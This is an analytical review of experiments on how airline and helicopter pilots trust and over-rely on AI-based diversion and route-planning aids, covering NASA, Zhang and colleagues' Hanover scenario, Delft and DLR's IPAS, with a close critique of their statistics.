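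### Three levels of explanation

Ho and colleagues tested explanations with 12 commercial airline pilots, each with more than 5,000 flying hours. The pilots worked through six diversions around Denver on PowerPoint slides, with no aircraft to fly and no time limit. For each one they assessed five possible landings, listed in random order. They saw two scenarios with each of three versions of the planner:

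- **Facts only:** the weather, runway, route and facilities for each option, with no evaluation by the planner.
- **Probability:** the same facts, plus the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%. (The other 66% meant having to abandon the attempt, not crashing.)
- **Reasoning:** all of the above, plus a rating and a short reason for each stage of the flight, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing.

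After each version, pilots filled in a trust questionnaire. The method description mentions eight statements, but the charts' scale runs from 7 to 49, which fits seven statements rated from 1 to 7. Ho and colleagues analysed the eighth, "The ELP was transparent", separately.

The seven statements are about pilots' willingness to depend on the planner. Pilots rated, for example, whether they would want it for a very hard task and whether they would be comfortable letting it make a diversion decision for them. No statement covers whether they could tell when it was wrong. Pilots score higher if they agree that they would rely on its top recommendation "without hesitation", although a pilot with well-placed trust would sometimes hesitate.

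Pilots trusted the planner least when it gave only facts, more when it added a probability, and most when it also gave its reasons. The overall effect was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 4.92). The F statistic compares the differences between versions with the unexplained variation in the pilots' answers, and it would exceed about 3.44 less than 5% of the time if the versions made no difference. When Ho and colleagues compared the versions in pairs, they found a significant difference only between the facts-only version and the one with reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that adding reasons raised trust above the level reached with the probability.

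The facts-only version is also a weak baseline for measuring trust, because it gave pilots an unranked shortlist with no evaluation, leaving them hardly any advice to trust. Part of the rise in trust may mean that pilots valued getting any evaluation at all. All 12 pilots preferred the reasoning version, but they did not rate it as significantly more transparent than the others, and they were no more confident in their own choices when using it.

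The pilots also sorted the landings into five safety categories, from excellent to unacceptable. Their categories matched the planner's more closely when they saw its reasoning than when they saw only facts. This is weak evidence that the reasoning persuaded them, because the planner's percentages were colour-coded by the same five categories, so pilots could have copied the answer from the screen. Agreement was still lower than Ho and colleagues expected, partly because some pilots judged safety by their own ability to fly the approach.

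### When pilots had information that the planner lacked

In three of the six scenarios, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots also knew about a sick passenger, a shattered windshield or a loss of cabin pressure, which the planner could not take into account. An airport's medical or maintenance facilities could then matter more than a small difference in landing risk. Pilots ranked the five options using everything they knew, and Ho and colleagues correlated their rankings with two others. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order.

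| Pilots' ranking compared with | Information | Facts only | Probability | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's ranking | Equal | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Planner's ranking | Unequal | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| "Expert" ranking | Equal | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| "Expert" ranking | Unequal | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Ho and colleagues made the "expert" ranking by pooling the 12 pilots' own answers, not those of independent experts. Comparing a pilot's answers with that ranking therefore measures how closely the pilot agreed with a group that included that pilot.

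Pilots clearly departed from the planner's ranking when they had information that it lacked. Their correlation with its ranking fell significantly, from 0.67 to 0.26, while their agreement with the group fell only from 0.73 to 0.61. This is the best evidence of well-placed trust in either experiment. But pilots could easily spot what the planner lacked, because they were told in the training document that it had no information about passengers or airport resources, alerted to the emergency, and asked on the worksheet to consider all the circumstances. Pilots in service might have to notice missing information without such help.

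In the unequal scenarios, pilots who saw the reasoning agreed more with the planner than pilots who saw only the facts (0.42 against 0.20) and less with the group (0.48 against 0.72). Overreliance would produce this pattern, and Ho and colleagues raised the possibility that the explanations had been too convincing. However, the change in agreement with the planner was not statistically significant. Each figure rests on only about a dozen rankings, and differences between the three emergencies could also explain the pattern. The result therefore neither shows nor rules out that the explanations misled pilots.

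### Six aircraft and not much time

The follow-up study was much closer to real work. It used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which NASA had built around the same algorithm. Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to play a future ground operator finding landing sites for six aircraft per scenario, under time pressure. Each pilot made 36 diversion decisions over six scenarios.

This time, all three versions of the tool recommended a specific runway. As before, the second version added a probability, and the third also added the reasoning. For three aircraft in each scenario, the option the planner calculated to be best had an 80% to 100% chance of a successful first landing (low risk). For the other three, it had only a 40% to 65% chance (high risk).

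Trust again rose with explanation, on the same seven-statement scale (F(2,22) = 4.39, p < 0.05). Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) describe this result more fully in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*. They count 13 pilots, and they adjusted for the order in which pilots used the versions because it affected how trust changed during the session. Pilots tended to trust the facts-only version less if they had already used one with explanations, so some of the difference in trust may reflect annoyance at losing a useful feature. This is tentative because there were only two or three pilots in each order.

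System logs recorded what the pilots did. Sadler and colleagues counted a recommendation as checked if the pilot opened the recommended airport's weather broadcast or approach chart. They counted a pilot as exploring if the pilot asked for the weather at another airport or the planner's evaluation of that airport.

| Share of recommendations | Facts only | Probability shown, with or without reasoning |
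|---|---|---|
| Checked, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Explored alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Explanations significantly reduced pilots' checking overall. They halved it for low-risk aircraft, also a significant change, but had no significant effect for high-risk aircraft. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots trusted the planner's risk estimate, but did not trust it to have found the best airport when the risk was high.

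A simpler explanation is that pilots looked for alternatives when they had more to gain. If the planner gives a runway a 95% chance of success, an alternative can be at most 5 percentage points better, compared with up to 45 points if the planner gives it a 55% chance. A pilot who trusted the planner equally in both cases would still have good reason to search harder in the second.

Adding the reasoning to the probability barely changed how much pilots checked and explored, although their trust scores were highest when they saw both. A designer who looked only at the logs would probably leave out the reasoning to save screen space, even though the questionnaire alone would lead them to conclude that it mattered.

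### Agreement did not clearly rise

In Sadler and colleagues' test, explanation had no significant effect on pilots' agreement with the planner (p > 0.10). This result does not support the claim in their abstract that pilots agreed more when the planner explained more. Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, depending on the version and the level of risk, which left limited room for it to rise.

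Risk had a significant effect on agreement (p = 0.046), but the paper describes its direction inconsistently. One passage describes agreement as increasing with risk, but the percentages show that pilots accepted a smaller share of recommendations for high-risk aircraft (73% to 86%) than for low-risk ones (79% to 95%). The percentages also fit better with the extra exploration for high-risk aircraft.

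For low-risk aircraft, 5 of the 12 pilots *always* accepted the recommendation when given only facts, 8 when given the probability, and 7 when given reasoning. For high-risk aircraft, the numbers were 5, 6 and 2. If the last figure is not due to chance, reasoning made pilots more willing to reject a recommendation that looked poor, which is nearly the opposite of the claim in the abstract. Sadler and colleagues did not test this difference separately, and it involves only a handful of pilots.

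### Efficiency or complacency

The fall in checking could mean that the explanations worked as intended. Pilots had six aircraft to land and not much time, and the probabilities helped them spend less of it on the easy cases. If the probabilities were accurate, much of the checking pilots skipped would have found no problems.

The same behaviour would be dangerous if a probability were wrong. For example, the planner might use an old weather report for one airport, and a pilot could discover this only by opening the current broadcast. At the rates in the experiment, at least 35% of pilots would miss the error when shown only facts, and at least 56% when shown a probability.

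The experiment can't distinguish between these readings or measure overreliance, because Sadler and colleagues did not deliberately include any wrong recommendations. Underreliance is only slightly easier to judge. Pilots turned down between 5% and 27% of the recommendations, and the planner's calculations, which count every refusal as a mistake, are not enough to show that the pilots were wrong. The planner's designers had doubts about some of its numbers, and the pilots may have had good reasons that its formulas left out. Before the experiment, two experts who tried the scenarios had asked to be able to give more weight to some factors, such as crosswind or airport facilities.

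The setting also limits the conclusions. The ground operator's job does not yet exist, and the participants were pilots rather than dispatchers. They could also divert an aircraft without consulting its captain, who might have caught some errors or questioned some good advice.

### What later work added

NASA's next version of the planner let operators use sliders to give more weight to distance, fuel, arrival time or medical care, and see how the ranking changed. This at least offers a remedy for the unequal scenarios on the slides, where pilots could see that something important was missing but had no way to adjust the planner to account for it.

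Four dispatchers and two pilots compared this version with a simpler one while following up to 30 aircraft. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues report that all six preferred the richer version and were more confident in the diversions they chose with it. But they were not significantly more willing to rely on a recommendation without hesitation (5.7 against 5.2 out of 9).

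In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues timed the same six people and tracked their gaze. Each change of flight plan took an average of 101 seconds with the richer version and 64 with the simpler one. With the richer version, the operators spent about twice as long looking at the planner (54 seconds against 28) and apparently less time on other displays, such as flight instruments and charts (10 seconds against 16), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They may have been examining the planner's advice more closely, or they may have relied on the explanation instead of making independent checks, as operators may have done at the earlier ground station. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better decisions but left the question open.

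The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of giving reasons. The richer version added the sliders and an electronic checklist as well. Brandt and colleagues report that both versions had a window with reasons, but Strybel and colleagues describe the simpler one as having none.

NASA then put the tool on a cockpit tablet, and 12 airline pilots used it in a simulator. In *Human-Automation Teaming*, Battiste, Lachter and colleagues conclude that the new features produce more trust when it is appropriate and less when it is not. That would be calibrated trust, which the earlier experiments could not show. But most of the data they report are ratings and comments on how usable and acceptable the tools were.

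There is some evidence that explanations can improve judgement as well as trust. In *Supporting mixed-initiative emergency flight planning by portraying procedure context information*, pilots had to quickly evaluate emergency flight plans, some of which gave the rationale for critical actions. Including the rationale improved some aspects of the pilots' reasoning about the plans.

Another way to build the planner is to model how pilots choose an emergency airport. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares AI methods for doing this, using a survey of professional pilots' preferences. Pilots may find such a model easier to understand and agree with, but it could also learn their mistakes. If the surveyed pilots shared the preference for long runways that NASA saw in 2010, the software could recommend an airport like Colorado Springs in blowing snow and give an explanation that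 pilots would find convincing.

Zhang and colleagues tested for complacency more directly, by planting flawed recommendations in a different diversion aid.

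## A diversion assistant with a hidden flaw: 32 airline pilots tested for overreliance

Before the 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, members of the same research group interviewed pilots about what they would want from a diversion aid. The pilots said they would never trust one blindly, but they also did not want to have to work out during an emergency whether to trust it. The experiment tested what pilots did when such an aid lacked an important piece of information.

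### What pilots said in interviews

In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots who had flown fighters. The pilots worried less about whether AI was trustworthy than about whether it would become a burden when situations got complicated. One said, "If everything goes as planned, flight automation is a dream," but thought the problems began when plans changed.

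In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed two mock-ups of a diversion aid to eight pilots averaging more than 10,000 flying hours. One mock-up ranked nearby airports and recommended the best. The other flagged possible problems at each airport, such as a storm on the way, and left the choice to the pilot. The interviewers then asked the pilots what they would do if a no-fly zone missing from the aid's data ruled out the best-looking airport.

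Several pilots disliked the premise. "Do I have to do that every single time?" asked one. Another would not use an aid that required such suspicion, because checking it would take more effort than making the decision alone. Seven of the eight said they would use the aid only if they could rely on it. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which reported on the first three of these interviews, described this as a demand for guaranteed trustworthiness.

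Yet six of the eight said they would double-check the aid, and five said they would reach their own decision before consulting it. These answers are compatible if pilots learn an aid's limits in training and on ordinary flights, then use it in an emergency to support their own thinking. But as one of the pilots pointed out, nobody can guarantee that an aid covers everything that might matter, so the crew has to think of anything its designers left out.

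### Four versions of one assistant

Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and gave each of them one of four versions of a diversion aid on a tablet. Eight pilots used each version.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency began |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Nothing | A ranked table of airports, with up to three recommended and possible problems highlighted |
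| Continuous hints | A table of airports, with possible problems highlighted | The same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
| Both | The table with hints | The ranked table with recommendations |
| Plain table | Nothing | The table, with no highlights or recommendations |

The pilots flew alone in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320, with a real sidestick and throttles. Thirty of them were first officers, and the median pilot had 2,500 flying hours. They thought aloud while they decided where to land, but did not have to fly there.

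The recommendations came from a scoring function that Zhang and colleagues wrote and tuned by hand, not from machine learning. It gave each airport a subscore for each criterion, such as fuel remaining or crosswind, multiplied each subscore by a weight, and added up the results. An airport lost more points for missing a criterion than it gained for beating it by the same amount. For example (with invented numbers), if the criterion is 30 minutes of fuel left on arrival, an airport the plane would reach with 20 minutes left might lose three points, while one it would reach with 40 might gain only one.

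Zhang and colleagues argue that with so many criteria, pilots would find it as hard to see what produced a recommendation as they would with a neural network. The aid is therefore a reasonable stand-in for studying how people respond to opaque advice. It is a weaker stand-in for studying the errors a trained model makes. Air traffic was deliberately left out of the aid's formula, so no choice of weights could make traffic count, whereas a trained model can also make mistakes with information it does have.

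Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. The first was an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, and the aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. Zhang and colleagues made this advice easy to accept so that pilots would begin with some trust in the aid. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Paris, including seven of the eight with the plain table, so their agreement with the aid is weak evidence of reliance on it.

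### Hanover fills up

In the third scenario, the pilots were flying from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, they learned that a power cut had closed Hamburg for at least several hours. The aid's first recommendation was Hanover, which is the usual backup for Hamburg and has good ground connections to it. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading for Hanover.

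The scenario came from a real diversion that one of the interviewed pilots had flown. The pilot had landed at an airport along the route rather than circle near Hanover until there was only enough fuel to land there. In the simulation, Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden were all suitable, but Zhang and colleagues gave them slightly worse weather so that Hanover would look better at first glance.

The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think about whatever they would on a real flight. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of capacity. The pilots who chose Hanover had therefore not considered traffic, which Zhang and colleagues counted as overreliance.

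| Number of pilots, out of 8 | Recommendations | Continuous hints | Both | Plain table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chose Berlin | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Chose another airport | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Pilots in NASA's slide experiment had coped better with missing information, but the gap there was easier to notice because a sick passenger makes a pilot think of hospitals. A closed airport less obviously brings other aircraft to mind, and most pilots in the recommendations group didn't consider them despite a general warning at the start of the session.

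As the last row of the table shows, two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with the plain table did so because Berlin was closer and didn't mention traffic, so they avoided the trap without noticing it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommendations steer pilots towards a particular airport than that they stop pilots from thinking about traffic, though either effect could put an aircraft in the queue for Hanover.

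### How much six against one can prove

Zhang and colleagues compared the recommendations group with the plain-table group using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. If the version made no difference, the same seven pilots would have chosen Hanover whichever group they were in, and the result would depend only on how those seven happened to be divided between the two groups of eight.

There are C(16,7) = 11,440 ways to pick 7 pilots out of 16. In C(8,6) × C(8,1) = 28 × 8 = 224 of them, six are in the recommendations group and one is in the other. In a further 8, all seven are in the recommendations group. The chance of a split at least this lopsided is therefore:

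p = (224 + 8) / 11,440 = 0.020

The test is one-sided because it counts only splits in the direction Zhang and colleagues predicted. Also counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles p to 0.04.

The relative risk is 6/8 divided by 1/8, so pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.92 to 39.18 for this figure, and a relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. They calculated the interval from the logarithm of the relative risk, which has a standard error of:

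√(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) = 0.957

The interval for the logarithm is then ln 6 ± 1.96 × 0.957, or −0.085 to 3.668, which converts back to 0.92 to 39.18. Most of the width comes from the term 1/1, because only one pilot with the plain table chose Hanover.

The 95% interval includes 1 even though p is 0.02, partly because the interval and the test use different standards. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, while a one-sided test at the 5% level puts the whole 5% at one end. The matching 90% interval runs from 1.24 to 29 and excludes 1. The 95% interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is rough with counts this small.

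The result is fragile whichever of these methods is used. If one fewer pilot with recommendations had chosen Hanover, p would have been 0.06. Zhang and colleagues also compared the other two AI versions with the plain table. A standard correction for three tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the result narrowly misses that. The result is still believable because Smith and colleagues had already found that the design of a flight-planning aid could make pilots much more likely to accept a poor plan. But "six times as likely" is not a reliable estimate of what would happen in service.

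The evidence that hints are safer than recommendations is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues did not test the AI versions against each other. The same one-sided test gives p = 0.30 for recommendations against hints (6 and 4 pilots) and p = 0.16 for recommendations against the version that combined both (6 and 3 pilots).

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots who reason forwards start from the situation, work out what matters, and then choose an airport, while those who reason backwards start from the recommended airport and look for reasons to accept or reject it. Pilots who reason backwards can miss a factor like traffic because they check the aid's answer against the aid's own table.

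The recordings of pilots thinking aloud support this account up to a point. After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations began with the airports that the aid put at the top. Only three of the eight with continuous hints began at the top of their table, while six generated options of their own, for example by looking for familiar airports. (Some pilots did both.)

In the Hanover scenario, five of the eight pilots who received recommendations considered the recommended airports, and all five chose Hanover. The other three ignored the recommendations, and two of them thought of traffic. This fits the theory, but the pilots chose whether to look at the recommendations, and those who ignored them may have been more independent-minded to begin with.

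Hints during normal flight are meant to encourage forward reasoning by helping pilots prepare. This worked best in the second scenario, a passenger's heart attack over the Atlantic, where five of the eight pilots with hints used a plan they had already made. Six of the eight pilots with both hints and recommendations used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had in mind, compared with two of the eight with only recommendations.

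Preparation helped much less at Hanover. Pilots had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they had plenty of time and needed an airport near Hamburg. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the recordings whether earlier hints changed how recommendations affected pilots' reasoning. The experiment therefore measured overreliance in a scenario where the proposed remedy had little chance to work, and the lower count for the combined version (3 versus 6) may have had another cause, such as chance.

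### Recommendations did not save the most time

After the engine failure, recommendations probably saved time. Pilots who had them decided 85 seconds faster on average than those with the plain table. Pilots with hints were 99 seconds faster, and pilots with both were 119 seconds faster, but the differences between the three AI versions were not statistically significant.

In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than pilots with only recommendations, who were less prepared for the advice they had to check. After the airport closure, when nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues used a lenient threshold of p < 0.1 for these comparisons. At the usual 0.05, the 85-second and 82-second differences would not be significant (p = 0.066 and 0.073).

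The timing also favours the versions with hints, because pilots who had them could study the table for a couple of minutes before timing began. Saving time after an engine fails is useful even if the pilot did some of the work earlier. But no group had the plain table during normal flight, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the hints from that of seeing the information sooner.

That matters because 30 of the 32 pilots said the aid's main value was quick access to a lot of information, which even the plain table provided. Pilots now collect much of this information from separate sources, and some airlines have them fill in a similar table by hand.

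### What pilots wanted to know

During the sessions and the interviews afterwards, 17 pilots asked what the aid took into account. They wanted to know, for example, whether the time to an airport included the approach, and whether the stopping distance allowed for the technical failure. Only three asked why the aid had made a particular recommendation, and four asked how it weighted the criteria.

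The gap is a little smaller than it looks, because all 32 pilots could ask what the table included but only 16 saw recommendations. Still, it is consistent with the earlier interviews, in which the eight pilots wanted to know where the system's information came from and how old it was, but none asked how the system worked.

These questions are good for catching missing information. If a pilot asks why Hanover came first, the aid will give accurate information about its weather, runway and fuel margin, but the pilot is more likely to learn about traffic by asking what the aid leaves out. The difference matters for anyone designing explanations, including the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which developed its own diversion adviser with airline pilots.

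Pilots could also edit the aid's criteria, and some used this to test its advice. When their preferred airport was not among the recommendations, they relaxed criteria they thought unimportant to see whether it would appear. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice and reconsidered the decision.

### The focus group and Casablanca

Zhang and colleagues had asked four other airline pilots to discuss draft versions of the scenarios. In the medical emergency scenario, the aircraft was about halfway between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the nearest suitable airport was Casablanca. The four pilots said they would instead fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, whichever was quicker. They wanted to stay in Europe, where they expected better medical care and an easier onward journey.

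On this advice, Zhang and colleagues kept Casablanca as the aid's recommendation to see how pilots would respond to an airport they didn't like. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose it. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger was having a heart attack. The aid did not appear to influence the choice, since seven of the eight pilots with the plain table also chose Casablanca.

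The focus group did better on Hanover, raising the traffic problem without prompting. But a group discussion can make a factor seem more obvious than it is to a pilot alone. Only 15 of the 32 pilots in the experiment gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover. If each of the four pilots in the focus group independently had a 5 in 8 chance of thinking of traffic, the rate in the plain-table group, the chance that at least one would mention it is 1 − (3/8)⁴, or 98%.

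### Helicopter pilots and the missed gap

An experiment at Delft University of Technology gives some independent evidence that direct advice can lead pilots to miss better options. Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, asked eight helicopter pilots to fly between waypoints in a simulator while avoiding bad weather. Each pilot used three displays:

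- **Plain map:** the helicopter, the waypoints and the bad weather.
- **Advice:** the same map, plus the shortest safe route with at most one turn.
- **Constraints:** the same map, plus the area where a single turn would be safe and ellipses showing how much distance it would add.

Friesen and colleagues then created two situations that the software could not handle. In one, the best route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns, so the software gave pilots a longer route around them. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map, but the software did not account for it and drew a route straight through it.

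| Pilots who chose the best route, out of 8 | Plain map | Advice | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New bad weather | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Total, out of 16 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

The display's effect was significant for the gap (p < 0.01) but not for the new weather (p = 0.018). Friesen and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were running several tests.

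No pilot followed the advice into bad weather. When the advised route was visibly dangerous, four of the eight still went round on the advised side, although the other side was now shorter. So the pilots checked the advice for danger, but they were less likely to check whether there was a better route. With the advice display, three of the seven pilots with usable fuel data judged that they could complete that leg and then ran out of simulated fuel, compared with one using the constraints display and none using the plain map. All three had taken the longer route.

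The pilots still rated the advice display highest, even in the situation with new weather, where its advice was plainly wrong. Friesen and colleagues describe this as a preference, but the pilots were rating the statement "I felt confident using the display." A pilot who never notices the gap has no reason to feel less confident. The helicopter also needed constant manual control, so pilots may have welcomed anything that reduced how much they had to think.

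The participants were less experienced than the airline pilots in Germany, and five of the eight held only private helicopter licences. The plain map did at least as well overall as the more elaborate alternative to advice, as the plain table had at Hanover. Pilots found the constraints display hard to learn, and some barely used its extra features.

### The engine fire that was not there

An experiment by Mosier and colleagues in the 1990s had already shown a gap between what pilots say about automation and what they do. Airline pilots used to screen-based cockpits flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following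 the Computer* (2000).

On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This was correct, and they presumably believed it, but it didn't predict their behaviour. The interviewed pilots' promises to double-check a diversion aid may not predict their behaviour either.

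Some pilots who acted on the false fire alarm may have been following a sensible habit, since pilots train to respond quickly to fire warnings and ignoring a real fire could be disastrous. The pilots advised to divert from Hamburg to Hanover had no such excuse, because they were under no time pressure.

Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for how they used the automation. This had no significant effect, but pilots who reported *feeling* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Certification could weaken that feeling. One pilot interviewed by Storath and colleagues said that after an accident, a pilot could show a judge a screenshot from an officially certified aid and say they had followed it.

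### Whether hints should replace recommendations

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should stop treating recommendations as the main purpose of decision support. They propose an aid that helps pilots throughout the flight and makes recommendations an optional step near the end of the decision. This is because recommendations increased overreliance, did not clearly save more time than hints, and divided the pilots. Eleven of the 32 rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful, while all accepted the hints. One pilot who had used the hints said, "I have the feeling that I'm using the system."

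However, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or suggested adding them. In the earlier interviews, five of the eight pilots also preferred the mock-up with recommendations, while two preferred the one with hints, although Storath and colleagues had reported after the first three interviews that pilots seemed to prefer hints. The ranking made good options easier to see, and the screen with hints was more cluttered. Five of the eight would have liked a combination. These preferences are weak evidence for either design, given how much the helicopter pilots liked the display that misled them.

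Hints can also mislead pilots. The aid highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runway usable. Pilots given the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. So the aid can push pilots towards Hanover without recommending it, by making the other airports look worse.

The experiment measured the harm of recommendations much better than their benefit, which is the largest gap in the case against them. It had no scenario in which pilots would probably choose badly on their own and the aid would recommend a better option. NASA's 2010 simulator trials had such a case, in which crews chose the long runway at Colorado Springs over the planner's safer option and crashed.

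If wrong advice is rare, even a small benefit from correct advice could outweigh the harm. If, for example, the advice were wrong on one diversion in 100, and a recommendation raised the chance of a bad choice on that diversion by 62.5 percentage points, as it did at Hanover (from 1 in 8 to 6 in 8), recommendations would add about 0.6 bad choices per 100 diversions. They would make up for this if they prevented a bad choice on about 0.6% of the other 99, assuming all bad choices are equally serious. The experiment doesn't show whether they would.

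One pilot suggested a compromise based on how a good captain asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer doesn't simply agree. An aid could likewise hold back its recommendation until the pilot has chosen an airport. Zhang and colleagues cite research outside aviation in which similar measures reduced overreliance, though users disliked them. In a real emergency, the extra step might also take time the crew doesn't have.

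A stronger test would need many more pilots. If the true rates of overreliance were 75% with recommendations and 50% with hints, a one-sided test would need about 45 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A stronger test would also need two-pilot crews, which Zhang and colleagues left out because pilots are hard to recruit. A second pilot might think of the traffic at Hanover, but both pilots would see the same recommendation, and automation bias persisted in two-person crews in simulator experiments from around 2000.

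## DLR's pilot advisory system: designing explanations with airline pilots

The pilots in the Hanover experiment often asked what the diversion aid took into account, but rarely why it made a recommendation. Since 2021, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), a cockpit system designed with such questions in mind. Its main task is to help crews choose an airport in an emergency. IPAS is a research demonstrator, so DLR can change whatever pilots misunderstand well before anyone seeks regulatory approval.

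### What pilots asked for

DLR started with interviews and videos of emergencies in simulators. *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System* (Würfel, Djartov and colleagues) reports that crews wanted help with decisions, especially when a technical failure or a sudden change at the destination forced them to pick another airport. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) adds that the seven airline pilots interviewed wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route, and a system that could work out what a technical fault meant for the rest of the flight. They also wanted to know which criteria the AI used and how old its data was.

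In *Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS*, Würfel and Flemisch (2024) report that pilots also worried they might struggle to understand the AI's results, or that interpreting them would take too much thought. An explanation therefore had to be short enough to use in an emergency.

### Cues that pilots interpret for themselves

DLR's goal is operational explainability. Würfel (2026), in *Operational explainability of AI*, defines this as a system's ability to explain AI-based results so that users such as pilots can understand, while working on the flight deck, how the AI calculated them. Even an accurate explanation would not meet this definition if it took an engineer an hour to study.

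To find out what pilots needed, DLR asked them to think aloud while they clicked through a mock-up with simulated AI results. *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* (Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies, 2024) draws four requirements for "interpretation cues" from this work. These cues are pieces of information from the AI's calculation that pilots are meant to combine with their own knowledge, so they can explain the result to themselves without understanding the whole algorithm.

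The emergency version of IPAS first shows how a fault affects the flight and what the crew now need from an airport. It then lists airports, each with an overall rating and coloured icons for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Selecting an airport shows the values behind the icons.

This approach makes good use of what pilots know, but a pilot's explanation may be wrong. A pilot who sees a poor wind rating might assume that the wind put an airport low on the list, when the runway mattered more. Cues taken from a calculation also can't show what the calculation leaves out, such as the traffic at Hanover.

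### Arrows and colours that pilots misread

Seven airline pilots then tested IPAS in five simulated emergencies. Würfel and Flemisch report that the pilots found it helpful and generally said they could understand the AI's information. Djartov and Würfel (2025), in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, also report that pilots received the system well and valued the extra options and the structure it gave to their decisions.

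Some pilots nevertheless misread parts of the display. Small green and red arrows showed how important each factor was to the AI's rating, but some pilots thought they showed a trend. A pilot could have taken an arrow beside the visibility to mean that fog was forming or clearing. Pilots also disagreed about what the colour red meant. Some thought it meant that a value was outside the permitted limits, and others thought it meant that the AI considered the value bad but not necessarily out of limits.

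A questionnaire could easily miss such mistakes, because a pilot who misreads an arrow has no reason to call it confusing. Asking pilots what a symbol means is safer than asking whether they understand it. Small studies are quite good at finding these problems. If one pilot in five would misread a symbol, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) that at least one of seven pilots will misread it.

Würfel and Flemisch also noticed that two pilots using IPAS together seemed to make decisions better as a crew. This was a chance observation, and DLR planned to test it and to compare how well crews decide with and without the system.

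### More explanation without clearly more trust

Ternus extended IPAS to normal flights, partly because pilots who used it only in rare emergencies would have little chance to learn when to trust it. The new version shows the route as a timeline, with messages about events ahead and advice on what to do.

In the experiment, 18 pilots flew two simulated flights to Munich. On the first, the crosswind there rose above the airline's limit, and on the second, snow threatened to close both runways. Nine pilots could open extra pages that explained each of the system's messages, named its data source, gave a confidence level and showed the details behind an airport's rating. The other nine had the same system without these pages. Ternus matched the groups by age and attitude to AI, and wrote the messages by hand with help from experts.

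| Average score, first flight / second flight | With extra pages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale (0–100) | 75.3 / 77.2 | 73.3 / 76.1 |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale (1–5) | 3.37 / 3.43 | 3.24 / 3.26 |
| SATI, seven-point version | 4.50 / 4.67 | 4.04 / 4.37 |
| Has enough information to trust the system adequately | 3.11 / 3.78 | 2.67 / 2.67 |

The average usability score across both groups and flights was 75.49, above the usual benchmark of 68, and 16 of the 18 pilots said they would like to use the system regularly. The groups did not differ significantly in overall trust on any questionnaire. The only significant difference in the trust results was that, after the second flight, pilots with the extra pages felt better informed about how far to trust the system (last row of the table).

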